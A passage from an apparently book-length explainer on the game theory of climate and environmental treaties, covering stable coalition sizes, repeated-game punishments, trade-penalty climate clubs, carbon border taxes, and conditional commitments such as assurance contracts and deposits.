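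2 × (K − 1) ≥ (K² − 1) / 2

Dividing both sides by K − 1 gives 2 ≥ (K + 1)/2, so K can be at most 3. This limit is the same for other values of b and c, which multiply both sides by the same factor, and it does not depend on the number of countries outside the treaty.

| Members, out of 10 | Member's payoff | Its payoff if it left | Outsider's payoff | Total abatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 12 |
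| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 21.5 | 22 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | none | 100 |

A treaty of three raises the ten countries' combined payoff from 95 to 143, while full cooperation would raise it to 500. With 195 countries, a treaty of three would close only about 0.03% of the gap. It is also unclear which three would sign, since each would rather stay out and get 15.5. Barrett's FAO report suggests that real differences between countries would help settle this, because some gain more from joining than others.

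### Large treaties and small gains

The number three comes from the particular formulas for benefits and costs. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) cites work by Karp and Simon that identifies conditions under which other formulas give much larger coalitions. In another version of Barrett's model, each further ton of abatement brings a smaller benefit, and the stable treaty can include anything from no countries to all of them. With many countries, however, large treaties are stable only when full cooperation would add very little to what countries do alone. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) concludes that treaties can do little to improve matters when many countries share a resource.

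A simpler game in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) makes the reason easy to see. Suppose each of 200 countries either cooperates or does not. Each country that cooperates gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1.

- If cooperating costs 10.5, a treaty of 11 is stable. Each member gets 11 − 10.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other ten would lose 0.5 each by carrying on, so they would stop, and the leaver would get nothing. A treaty of 12 is not stable, because the other 11 would carry on without the leaver. Full cooperation would have given every country 189.5.
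- If cooperating costs 199.5, a treaty of all 200 is stable for the same reason. It achieves full cooperation, which is worth 0.5 to each country.

A country stays in a treaty only if its departure would make the other members stop abating, and they would stop only if the treaty was barely worthwhile for them. In the climate model, the other members abate only a little less after a departure, which is too weak a punishment when abatement costs rise steeply and the departing country saves a lot.

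Barrett argued in FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* that the Montreal Protocol fits the theory, despite its nearly universal membership and strict limits. A 1988 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that joining would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion, and that making the same cuts alone would still bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion. So the treaty may have required little that the United States would not have done anyway. This reasoning applies less to poorer countries, which received money for joining and faced a trade ban if they did not.

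Members can also make a treaty larger by asking less of one another. Harstad describes a result by Finus and Maus in which members give one another's payoffs a weight w, between 0 and 1, when they set their targets. The largest stable treaty then has 1 + 2/w members, which is three when w = 1 and ten when w = 2/9. Each of the ten abates 3 units and gets a payoff of 25.5, more than even the outsiders get under the treaty of three.

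Harstad thinks this helps explain why the Paris Agreement attracted far more countries than the Kyoto Protocol. But at the largest stable size, members abate 3 units each however many countries there are, while the efficient level with 195 countries is 195 units each. The terms must also stay modest, because once everyone has joined, the members could all gain by tightening the targets together, but some would then want to leave.

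### Threatening to end the whole treaty

Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion by assuming, like Martimort and Sand-Zantman, that a single departure ends the whole agreement and leaves the remaining members each acting alone. In the ten-country model, a country that leaves then gets 9.5 instead of 50. Even nine countries that left together and formed their own treaty would get only 41.5 each, so full cooperation is stable. If countries differ, the result also requires payments that make every country and every group of countries better off inside the treaty.

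Here too the threat is hard to believe, because the remaining nine would each get 41.5 by keeping the treaty and only 9.5 by dissolving it. A country that expects them to keep it will leave and collect 81.5. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) adds that the theory predicts full cooperation whenever countries arrange suitable payments, so it cannot explain why they find global cooperation so hard.

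In *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, Chander (2003) defends the assumption by supposing that countries look ahead to the final outcome of a departure, when treaties may have merged or broken apart. This argument has some merit, because a treaty of nine is not stable either, and one departure could lead to others. Harstad explains a version in which countries can leave but not return. A treaty of four is unstable, so a country that leaves a treaty of five expects another to follow. It would then get 15.5 outside a treaty of three, compared with 17.5 if it stays. The treaty of five is therefore stable, and by the same reasoning so is a treaty of eight.

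With ten countries, this chain reaction does not protect full cooperation. If one country leaves the treaty, a second follows, but the other eight stay, and the first to leave gets 65.5 instead of 50. Foresight makes partial collapse credible and supports treaties larger than three countries, which is a real improvement, but Chander and Tulkens's result requires the treaty to collapse completely.

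Some real treaties can collapse if a member withdraws or violates them, and Barrett's examples suggest when this threat works. Under the fur seal treaty that the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (for Canada) signed in 1911, any party could end the agreement with nine months' notice if the parties could not settle a violation. A North Pacific fisheries treaty between the United States, Canada and Japan ended if any of them withdrew. Afghanistan, India, Iran and Pakistan agreed to control desert locusts under a treaty that lapses when fewer than three members remain, unless the last two choose to continue. A country has little reason to fight locusts at home if its neighbours don't, so the threat to stop is believable. A plant protection agreement signed by 22 countries also ends when fewer than three remain, but with so many members, that clause does not deter a single departure. A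 later section covers clauses that set a higher minimum.

### Repeated play and forgiveness

Maggi and Morelli's threat to end cooperation for good after one refusal can also deter cheating on a climate treaty. Suppose the ten countries cooperate fully until one cheats and then act alone for ever. A country that cheats gets 90.5 instead of 50 in that year, a gain of 40.5. In every later year it gets 9.5 instead of 50, a loss of 40.5. Cheating does not pay if

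40.5 ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × 40.5

which holds when the discount factor δ is at least ½. Barrett's FAO report shows that this threshold is the same for any number of countries. Most governments presumably give next year more than half the weight of this one, so on this argument almost any treaty could work.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the punishment needs to last only two years if the others always detect cheating, and three years if they detect it half the time. Better monitoring therefore allows shorter punishments, or deeper cuts for the same punishment.

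But as in the voting model, punishment also hurts the punishers, so they would be tempted to forgive the cheat. Economists call an agreement *renegotiation-proof* if the punishers would rather carry out the punishment than forgive.

One way to achieve this is to require a country that cheated to cooperate alone for a while before the others resume. In Barrett's game with a cost of 10.5, each of the other ten countries in a treaty of 11 gets 1 during this punishment, compared with 0.5 if all 11 resumed cooperating at once. They therefore prefer to punish, and the agreement holds if countries are patient enough. In a treaty of all 200, the others would get 1 instead of 189.5, so they would forgive the cheat immediately. The largest treaty that holds is 11, the same as when the game is played once.

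Repeating the game can sustain a larger treaty than playing it once when abatement has diminishing benefits. In one of Barrett's examples, no treaty is stable if the game is played once, but repetition supports full cooperation among as many as 67 countries. Lowering the unit cost of abatement from 0.99 to 0.65 raises the limit to 102. But countries also abate more on their own when the cost is lower, so a given number of them would gain less than half as much by cooperating.

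Barrett used these results in a dispute over why states mostly keep their treaties. Chayes and Chayes credited an international norm and saw little need for sanctions, while Downs, Rocke and Barsoom thought states kept their treaties because they avoided demanding ones. When Barrett assumed that every state keeps every treaty it signs, the largest treaty in the game above still had 11 members, because the norm does not oblige anyone to sign. Harstad considers compliance harder to secure than participation, since a member that cheats in secret benefits from the others' full effort until they find out. In the climate model, a member gets 90.5 by cheating and 81.5 by leaving openly.

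Battaglini and Harstad found a punishment for staying out of a treaty that the remaining members may want to carry out. In their model, countries negotiate emission limits but each decide how much to invest in clean energy. A country that has already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask more of it at the next negotiation. Countries therefore invest little when a negotiation is near. If a country stays out, the others may sign only a short treaty, hoping that it will join next time. Everyone then invests less, which hurts the country that stayed out.

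Under Harstad's formulas with a discount factor of 0.9, a treaty can have up to 39 members if the cost of adding clean energy rises about as fast as the cost of using less energy. If the cost of clean energy rises twice as fast, the limit is four. The result also depends on timing. When Eichner and Kollenbach changed the order of decisions so that short treaties no longer discouraged investment, the stable coalition was small again.

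### Paying outsiders to abate

Dutta and Mateen keep the original one-period model but let members pay non-members to abate more. With ten countries, a treaty of five is stable. Its members abate 5 units each and pay each non-member 12.5 to abate 6 units instead of 1. This payment equals the non-member's extra cost minus its extra benefit. Total abatement is 55, compared with 16 without payments.

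Members get 30 each and outsiders 49.5, so both do better than under the treaty of three. Countries with high abatement costs gain most from membership, which suggests that rich countries would make the payments. Carraro and Siniscalco concluded in 1993 that payments could not enlarge a treaty unless some members committed to staying, but they considered lump sums paid to countries that joined and abated as much as the donors.

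The treaty of five holds because the remaining four stop paying outsiders to abate if a member leaves, so the leaver gets 21.5 instead of the 30 it had. But stopping also hurts the four, who would each get 14 without payments and 26 if they paid outsiders to abate 5 units each. If they kept paying, the leaver would gain by leaving, getting 41.5. They could cut payments by less and still deter departures, provided they paid for no more than 2.7 units from each outsider, but they would want to pay for more. Dutta and Mateen write that their treaty needs no commitment to remain a member, but it does need a commitment to the payment rule, and in this respect it resembles Chander and Tulkens's threat.

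Countries can reach the optimum of 100 if each can pay every other. Each country promises 4.5 to each of the others that abates 10 units. A country that abates 10 then receives 40.5, exactly enough to make it willing to do so. No country gains by withdrawing a promise, because it would save 4.5 and lose 9 units of someone else's abatement. The payments cancel out, and each country ends with 50. Worse equilibria also exist, in which each country waits for others to pay. Dutta and Mateen show that these disappear if countries announce their promises one after another.

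All of this assumes that countries keep their promises to pay. After the others have abated, a country could save 40.5 by paying nothing, and no court would make it pay. The payments therefore prevent free-riding on abatement only if something else prevents free-riding on the payments. The record so far is not encouraging. Dutta and Mateen cite a press report that the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects in poorer countries, had received $9.3 billion by October 2023, when estimates of the investment needed ran to trillions a year.

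### Coalitions in the laboratory

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) tested whether people form the small coalitions that theory predicts. Students played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could put some into a common pool. Each point in the pool paid every player 0.4 points in some groups and 0.65 in others. Before contributing, players could volunteer for an organisation whose members had to contribute everything. The organisation cost 2 points in total and formed only if all the volunteers confirmed it. Outsiders could contribute nothing and still share the pool.

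Players who care only about their own points should form the smallest organisation that leaves its members better off, which has three members at a return of 0.4 and two at 0.65.

| | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted members, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Proposed organisations that went ahead | 43% | 61% |
| Of these, organisations with all four players | 83% | 68% |
| Predicted average contribution | 15 | 10 |
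| Actual average contribution | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| Average contribution in groups without the option | 5.0 | 12.4 |

People therefore did worse than predicted at the lower return and better at the higher one, though groups at the higher return already contributed a lot without an organisation. Larger organisations formed than the theory allows, but often none formed. When exactly three players volunteered at the lower return, they formed an organisation only 23% of the time. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to volunteers thinking it unfair to contribute for a free rider's benefit. In a further test, members could contribute less but paid a penalty if they did. Players learned more slowly, but the results were otherwise similar.

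These refusals are only weak evidence for Chander and Tulkens, because players lost little by giving up a profitable partial coalition when someone stayed out. At the lower return, each member of an organisation of three earned 23.3 points. When no organisation formed, players still contributed 4.2 points on average and earned about 22.5. By contrast, the nine countries in the climate model would have to give up 32 of their 41.5.

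Governments sometimes talk the way the players behaved. When the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the treaty would succeed without the Americans. Yet 37 countries took on binding targets, and the others did not dissolve the treaty when Canada pulled out in 2011.

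## Trade penalties and clubs: making it costly to stay outside

When a country leaves a climate treaty, the only way the other members can punish it through climate policy is to abate less, which hurts them too. A trade penalty could avoid this. Nearly every country wants to sell to the others, so members could charge outsiders for access to their markets.

### Withholding trade instead of the climate

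In 1965 James Buchanan described a club as a voluntary group whose members share the cost of something they can keep to themselves, such as a golf course. A stable climate cannot support such a club because nobody can withhold it from outsiders. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes tying climate protection to a benefit that members can withhold. Members of a *climate club* would make domestic polluters pay at least an agreed price for carbon, through a tax or tradable permits, and would put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

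Members have a reason to carry out this threat. Foreign sellers usually cut their prices a little to keep their customers, so they bear part of the tariff. The importing country then gains overall, but only while the tariff stays small and outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs.

In the ten-country climate model, suppose the club asks each member to abate q units while outsiders abate 1, and each member's tariff costs an outsider 1. A country that joins gains q − 1 from its extra abatement and pays (q² − 1)/2 for it. Leaving tariffs aside, it loses

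(q − 1)² / 2

whatever the others do. It joins once the tariffs it would escape cost at least that much.

| Units asked of each member | Loss from joining, before tariffs | Members needed to attract another |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 (the efficient level) | 40.5 | more than there are countries |

Two countries can start a club that requires 3 units from each member. Each new member makes staying out less attractive, until all ten countries have joined and each gets 25.5, compared with 9.5 when they all act alone. If the same two countries require 4 units, no other country joins, although all ten would stay in a 4-unit club if they were already members.

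Nordhaus estimated how high the tariffs would need to be with a model of 15 regions, using 2011 data on output, emissions and trade. He tried tariffs from 0 to 10% and four carbon prices, each equal to the damage that a ton of emissions was assumed to do worldwide. He called a club stable only if no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving together.

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all regions join | Tariff needed |
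|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 2–3% |
| $25 | 18% | 2–3% |
| $50 | 36% | 5% for over 90% of the possible gain |
| $100 | 72% | even 10% does not attract everyone |

In Nordhaus's climate club model, no country joined at any carbon price when there was no tariff. He also started the model with a coalition of the countries that had accepted Kyoto Protocol targets, again without a tariff, and it collapsed in every run.

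At a carbon price of $25 a ton, joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year if there were no tariffs. If the other rich countries had joined and charged outsiders a 4% tariff, the United States would be $44.1 billion better off inside than outside. But $36.7 billion of that would come from its own tariffs on countries still outside, and this gain would disappear if everyone joined. A safer comparison assumes that all the other regions are members. A 2% tariff would then cost the United States about $10 billion if it stayed outside, only a little more than the $8.2 billion it would save by not joining.

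High carbon prices are harder to enforce because the cost of joining grows much faster than the price. A country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage would, on its own, choose a carbon price of $2.50 when the efficient price is $25, and $10 when the efficient price is $100. The gap is four times as large in the second case, and the cost of closing it is more than four times as large, while the tariff penalty stays the same. With medium tariffs, so few regions joined the $100 club that the average carbon price worldwide was lower than under the $50 club.

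*Climate Club Futures* (Nordhaus, 2021) extended the analysis to many periods. Nordhaus found that neither trade sanctions nor rapid progress in clean technology would achieve ambitious climate goals alone, but that the two together could. Better technology lowers the cost of joining, so a modest tariff can be enough to make staying outside more expensive.

### Taxing the carbon in imports

A *carbon border tax* charges importers for the carbon dioxide emitted in making their goods, usually at the price domestic producers pay. It is mainly meant to prevent *leakage*, in which production and emissions move to countries with weaker rules. The European Union's version, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, took full effect in January 2026 for cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Under rules adopted in 2025, importers start buying certificates for their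 2026 imports in February 2027. The EU deducts any carbon price already paid abroad, so a foreign government that taxes its own exporters' emissions can collect revenue that would otherwise go to the EU.

This gives foreign governments some reason to price carbon, but a weak one. According to *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025), a dollar of output typically involves about 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide. A carbon price of $100 a ton therefore adds only 3 cents, equivalent to a 3% tariff, and in the EU's case it applies only to the goods covered. Much of a country's carbon also comes from products it doesn't export. American coal power stations emit a great deal, but, as Nordhaus notes, the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity.

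*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) estimates the most that border taxes could achieve, using a model of 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. If every country set the carbon tax that suited it best, world emissions would fall by 5.4%. Border taxes chosen in the same self-interested way would cut the remaining emissions by 1.3%. A worldwide carbon tax equal to the full damage from emissions would instead cut the remaining emissions by 37.6%, so border taxes achieve only 3.4% of what cooperation could add.

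This is partly because industries that trade little produce over 80% of the emissions from production. Border taxes also reduce demand for fuel, which lowers its price and leads countries such as Russia and Saudi Arabia to burn more. Finally, in the model, each foreign firm's tax depends on its industry's national average emissions, so a steel mill that cleans up its own furnaces hardly lowers its bill. The EU's mechanism partly avoids this problem because it uses data from individual firms where possible.

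Mavroidis and Tarr, in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, argue that the EU's carbon border tax protects European producers from carbon-intensive imports, which makes climate policy easier to defend politically. But they cite estimates that such taxes cannot fully offset even the leakage caused by the EU's own policies, and they conclude that the EU's tax will not induce other countries to cut emissions.

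### Deep clubs and wide clubs

Nordhaus tested a fixed set of prices and tariffs. Bourany searches for the combination of carbon price, tariff and membership that maximizes world welfare. If countries could not free-ride, the best price would be $131 a ton. Because they can, the best club charges $114 and puts a 48% tariff on outsiders (the paper's abstract rounds these to $110 and 50%). Saudi Arabia, Iran, Nigeria, Russia and some other former Soviet states stay out.

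A higher carbon price makes each member cut emissions more but drives some members away. Lowering it from $131 to $114 keeps several countries in South Asia and the Middle East in the club. Lowering it to around $50 would also bring in Russia, but the other members would cut emissions so much less that the world would be worse off. The best club cuts emissions by 38% and achieves about 90% of the welfare gain that would be possible without free-riding.

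The club cannot solve the problem by raising the tariff further, because a country can lose no more than its gains from trade. In Bourany's model, a 500% tariff imposed by every other country would cost Europe and much of East Asia more than 5% of consumption, but Russia and the Middle East considerably less. Dropping a $131 carbon tax while everyone else keeps it would be worth about 1.5% of consumption to Europe and nearly 4% to Russia. Fuel exporters also lose less from staying outside because the basic version of the club puts no tariff on oil and gas. A tariff of about 30% on outsiders' oil and gas would bring them in, even at the higher carbon price.

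The club could also use a carbon border tax as its penalty, but it would have to charge about $1,250 a ton on imports to match a 50% tariff. If it had to charge the same price at the border as at home, the best price it could achieve would be $45 a ton, and Russia and many countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Latin America would stay outside.

### Who starts, and why the estimates differ

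Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assume that a few core members start the club and the other countries decide whether to join. Members charge outsiders the border taxes that benefit members most, and outsiders retaliate with the taxes that benefit outsiders most. The model then computes the highest carbon price at which every country joins. As in the ten-country example, a stronger starting group can demand a higher price. When the EU and the United States start the club with a carbon price of $53, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey join in the first round, while Australia and India join last.

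*A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements* (Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri, 2026) replaces the club with the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most world trade. Its members would have to accept a common carbon price or see the existing trade agreements dissolve. All of them would accept $61 a ton. A fund that shared out part of the carbon revenue by a simple formula would raise this to $127 (the abstract gives $119). The price could reach $278 if the designers knew exactly which countries needed compensation and how much, but this is private information.

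| Estimate | Penalty for staying out | Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions | Who stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 5% tariff | $50 | Up to 36% | A few regions |
| Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, started by the EU | Members' best border taxes | $36 | 13.4% | Nobody |
| Started by the EU and the US | Same | $53 | 18.6% | Nobody |
| Started by the EU, the US and China | Same | $89 | 28.0% | Nobody |
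| Bourany | 48% tariff | $114 | 38% | Several fuel producers |
| Farrokhi and colleagues, no fund | End of trade agreements | $61 | 38.0% | Nobody |
| Farrokhi and colleagues, with fund | Same | $127 | 51.6% | Nobody |

Much of the variation comes from the penalties. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate that a country benefits most from levying a border tax of around 17% on a typical product. Bourany's 48% tax is far higher, so members might be tempted to lower it. Ending the trade agreements is an even harsher threat but a less believable one, because average consumption would fall by 2.6% in the countries making it.

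The models also differ in how much a given carbon price cuts emissions. A price of $61 cuts them by 38% in the 2026 model, which represents fuels in more detail, while $89 cuts them by only 28% in the 2025 model. The carbon prices in the table are therefore a poor guide to which club would cut emissions most.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's main figures for clubs and border taxes need careful reading too. They report that a club achieves 33% to 68% of the ideal cut in emissions, depending on who starts it, against 3.4% for border taxes. The club figures are shares of the full 41% cut under a worldwide carbon tax, whereas the 3.4% leaves out what countries' own carbon taxes achieve. Border taxes and those carbon taxes together cut emissions by 6.6%, so the club cuts them by two to four times as much.

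### The ozone precedent

The Montreal Protocol has used trade penalties since 1990, when its members stopped importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Members stopped exporting the chemicals to those countries in 1993. Non-members that can show they comply with the limits are exempt, so the bans depend more on what a country does than on whether it has signed.

Only 46 countries ratified the Montreal Protocol at first, but they included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Every country had ratified it by 2009. *Earth stewardship* attributes this success "in part" to the threat of trade restrictions. Nordhaus cites a survey by Barrett, which found that the few treaties that got countries to do much more for a global public good included penalties in areas other than the problem being addressed.

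It is hard to say how much the ban mattered. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the ban on imports from non-members took effect but also after members had agreed to pay poorer countries' costs. The money probably mattered to them at least as much as the ban. Rich countries such as the United States had good reason to join anyway. The ban also cost members little, since it affected only a handful of chemicals and some products containing them, while a climate club would tax all trade with outsiders. The protocol is good evidence that governments will put a trade penalty in an environmental treaty, but weaker evidence that such a penalty could make a country give up coal.

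### Retaliation and trade law

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour allow retaliation, and every country still joins at the prices in the table. In Bourany's model, the effect of retaliation depends on its strength. If outsiders match 10% of the club's tariff, the best carbon price falls below $100. If they match all of it, the club does best to threaten a 100% tariff, and every country then joins at a carbon price of $131 without anyone paying a tariff. But imposing a tariff that high would also hurt the members, so outsiders might not believe the threat.

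A large economy can also threaten back, as the United States did in the 2025 dispute over shipping emissions. Mavroidis and Tarr concede that American participation, or at least the absence of American countermeasures, may be crucial to any club.

WTO members must generally give one another equal treatment, so a tariff based on a country's climate policy needs an exception. Nordhaus wanted to amend trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. Mavroidis and Tarr answer that only two WTO amendments have ever passed and that they took about twenty years. They rely on Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which allows measures to conserve "exhaustible natural resources". A WTO panel has accepted that this covers limits on greenhouse gases. In a dispute over shrimp, the WTO ruled that an importing country must accept other ways of reaching the same environmental goal.

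Their club would therefore ask for net-zero emissions by 2050, by any method, instead of a carbon price. Bhutan, which already has net-zero emissions but no carbon price, would qualify. Outsiders would pay high tariffs on carbon-intensive goods and a surcharge of up to 10% on most others, and members that missed their interim targets would also pay rising tariffs. Mavroidis and Tarr expect a panel to uphold this but acknowledge that some legal questions are unsettled. The general surcharge looks most vulnerable to legal challenge because it applies to goods whatever their carbon content, which also makes it a strong penalty.

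### Small clubs and the charge of bullying

A club of two or three countries has little power over outsiders, and its members would pay for expensive emissions cuts at home while cheap ones elsewhere were not made. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, suggests asking less of outsiders than of members. Members of the first tier set their own carbon price, and everyone else must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs.

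Suppose two of the ten countries form the first tier and require the other eight to abate half as much as they do. When each member abates one more unit, total abatement rises by 6 units, 2 from the members and 4 from the others. The members therefore abate 6 units each instead of 2, and the others abate 3 each. Complying costs each of the eight 2, which is the most that two members' tariffs can enforce.

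| | Total abatement | Payoff of each of the two | Payoff of each of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of two, no tariffs | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| Tiered club | 36 | 18 | 31.5 |

Iverson's estimates follow the same pattern. An ordinary club of only the United States and the EU would achieve 9% of the efficient abatement, compared with 7% if all countries acted alone. Adding a second tier of countries that had to charge 43% of the members' carbon price would raise this to 32%. If the first-tier members did not cooperate with each other, for example because one was too big for the other to punish, the figure would fall to 16%. A first tier of the United States and the EU is stable in the model, but the United States is now leaving the climate convention itself.

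Iverson also considers the objection that such clubs are "neocolonial bullying", since rich countries would be coercing poorer ones over a problem the rich largely caused. Iverson replies that some coercion is unavoidable, that the strongest economies are best placed to apply it, and that second-tier countries gain most because they get a better climate at a lower carbon price. The last point holds only if those countries value the climate as much as the model assumes, and a government that values it less will see the club only as a threat.

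Clubs can make concessions to poorer countries. Nordhaus would exempt countries below an income threshold, and Mavroidis and Tarr would give developing countries with low emissions until 2055 and access to a fund. But neither proposal would exempt large developing countries that burn a lot of coal, because the club needs their cuts most. In 12% of the cases that Nordhaus simulated, a region ended up worse off than it would have been without a club. South Africa was among the most frequent losers because it had to choose between expensive abatement and heavy penalties on its exports.

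## Promises that bind only if others act

A climate club penalizes countries that stay outside. Countries can also persuade one another to act by making a *conditional commitment*, a promise to act that binds only if specified others act too. A later section covers promises of the same form by AI developers to slow down if their rivals do.

A conditional promise can secure cooperation where an unconditional one fails. In the two-country climate game without a tipping point, the joint optimum is for each country to abate 2 units, but if A commits to abate 2 unconditionally, B still abates only 1. If A instead commits to abate 2 only if B does too, and otherwise 1, B matches A because it gets a payoff of 2 by abating 2 units and 1.5 by abating 1. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that conditional commitments are much harder to construct, because they bind a party to a more complex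 pattern of behaviour.

The idea of conditional promises goes back at least to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1956 that a bargainer may need to "commit himself to a conditional choice", according to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021). Two such promises can be consistent with more than one outcome. If A and B each promise to abate 2 units if the other does, they keep their promises whether both abate 2 or both abate 1. Most schemes therefore add a rule that selects the combination with the most abatement.

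| Form | What a party promises | If the others do too little |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum participation clause | To obey a treaty once enough states have ratified it | The treaty does not take effect |
| Assurance contract | To pay if pledges reach a target | It gets its money back |
| Dominant assurance contract | The same | It gets its money back and a bonus |
| Matching offer | To do more as others do more | It does less |
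| Deposit | To do its share or lose money it has already paid in | It gets the deposit back |
| Uniform common commitment | To do as much as every other member | Everyone's duty falls to the lowest level proposed |

### A threshold, with and without a bonus

Suppose a tsunami warning network is worth 15 to each of ten countries and costs 60. Every country will receive the warnings whether or not it pays. Under an assurance contract, each country that signs pays 10 if at least six sign, and nobody pays if fewer do. The organiser keeps any surplus. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed paying signers a bonus if the threshold is missed. The table gives one country's payoff with and without a bonus of 1.

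| Other countries that sign | It signs, no bonus | It signs, bonus of 1 | It does not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Without the bonus, nobody signing is an equilibrium, because a country gets 0 whether it signs alone or stays out. If signing takes even a little effort, such as a debate in parliament, each country strictly prefers to stay out when it expects the others to. With the bonus, any country still outside gains by signing whenever fewer than six have signed. Nobody signing is then no longer an equilibrium, and only outcomes with exactly six signatories are stable.

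A country that is sure six others will sign still gets more by staying out (15) than by signing (5). The bonus does not determine which six countries will pay. If each country signs with the same probability, at least six sign only 12% of the time in equilibrium without a bonus. A bonus of 1 raises this to 27%, and a bonus of 3 raises it to 40%.

The organiser can remove this temptation by making the contract take effect only if all ten countries sign, and charging each 6. A country that signs then gets 9 if the others all sign and the bonus if they don't. A country that stays out gets 0. Signing is therefore a dominant strategy, which gives Tabarrok's contract its name. But if one country does not value the network at all, it will refuse, and the organiser will owe bonuses to the other nine.

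The organiser therefore bears the risk. If every country behaves as the theory predicts, the organiser pays nothing. In the example where countries sign at random, the organiser would pay out 2.8 on average with a bonus of 1 and 7.3 with a bonus of 3. Rich countries or a development bank could take on this risk for a treaty, but governments might sign a treaty they expected to fail just to collect the money.

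Robertas Zubrickas devised a version in which countries choose how much to pledge and share a bonus pool in proportion to their pledges if the total falls short. *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016) gives the condition for it to work. Suppose pledges for the network add up to exactly 60 and the pool is B. A country that pledged x gets 15 − x. By trimming its pledge slightly, it could make the campaign fail and collect about x/60 × B instead. It therefore pledges at most

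x = 15 × 60 / (60 + B)

With a pool of 30, no country pays more than 10. With a pool of 90, none pays more than 6, so all ten must pay 6 each and nobody can free-ride. If the pool is any larger, some country always prefers failure, so the limit is the network's net benefit, 150 − 60 = 90. To get the best result, the organiser has to know the net benefit and be able to afford losing a pool of that size.

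### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested bonuses on 280 students in groups of ten. In each round, a project needed 300 experimental dollars in pledges and was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only their own value. Students had two minutes to pledge and could see what the others had pledged. If the project missed its target, they got their pledges back, plus a 20% bonus in some treatments.

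| | No bonus | 20% bonus on all pledges | 20% bonus on pledges in the first minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonus paid per project | none | 21.4 | 12.8 |

The two bonus schemes did not differ statistically significantly in success, but the early bonus cost much less. When every pledge earned a bonus, students tended to wait until the last few seconds, and some projects then narrowly failed. With an early bonus of 10%, only 49% of projects were funded.

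The early bonus could also pay for itself, because more projects succeeded. If the project actually cost 273 and the organiser kept the rest, the average profit was 16.4 with the early bonus, 15.4 without any bonus, and 3.1 with a bonus on all pledges.

Every project in the experiment was worth more than it cost, so the results are little evidence of how bonuses work for bad projects. In *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025), organisers with good projects are more likely to offer a bonus because they are less likely to have to pay it, so contributors can take the offer as a sign of quality. The software also collected pledges automatically from students in successful groups, whereas a government that has signed a treaty still has to carry it out.

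### Paying a deposit first

Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, propose a scheme that deals with this problem:

1. Each country decides whether to pay a deposit into a neutral fund, which an organisation such as the World Bank could run.
2. If any country has not paid, the fund returns all the deposits and every country does as it likes.
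3. If all have paid, each country chooses how much to contribute.
4. The fund returns the deposits of countries that did their agreed share and keeps the others.

In the ten-country climate model, a country that abates 1 unit instead of the agreed 10 gains 40.5, whatever the others do. A deposit of 41 therefore makes compliance a dominant strategy, but that is more than four times the 9.5 each country gets when all act alone. If the agreed share is 4 units, a country gains only 4.5 by cheating, so a deposit of 5 is enough, and each country gets 32. Gerber and Wichardt also suggest checking contributions more often. With monthly checks, the deposit for 10 units could be about a twelfth as large.

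The fund only has to refuse to return money, rather than collect a fine from an unwilling government. It can also require each country to prove that it did its share.

The second step is the weak point. If nine countries have paid and the tenth refuses, the nine are supposed to take back their deposits and each act alone. This threat is as hard to believe as the one in Chander and Tulkens's model, because the nine would do better to set up their own fund, and a country that expects this will stay out. Even if the threat were believable, nobody paying a deposit would also be an equilibrium, for the same reason that nobody may sign a plain assurance contract. A small administrative charge on deposits makes this outcome harder to escape, because a country that paid alone would lose money.

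### Offers that build on one another

With a matching offer, a country need not guess how much others will do. Suppose A promises to match every unit that B abates. Each unit from B then produces 2 units in total, which are worth 2 to B, so B abates until an extra unit costs it 2. With the numbers above, each country abates 2 units, which is the joint optimum.

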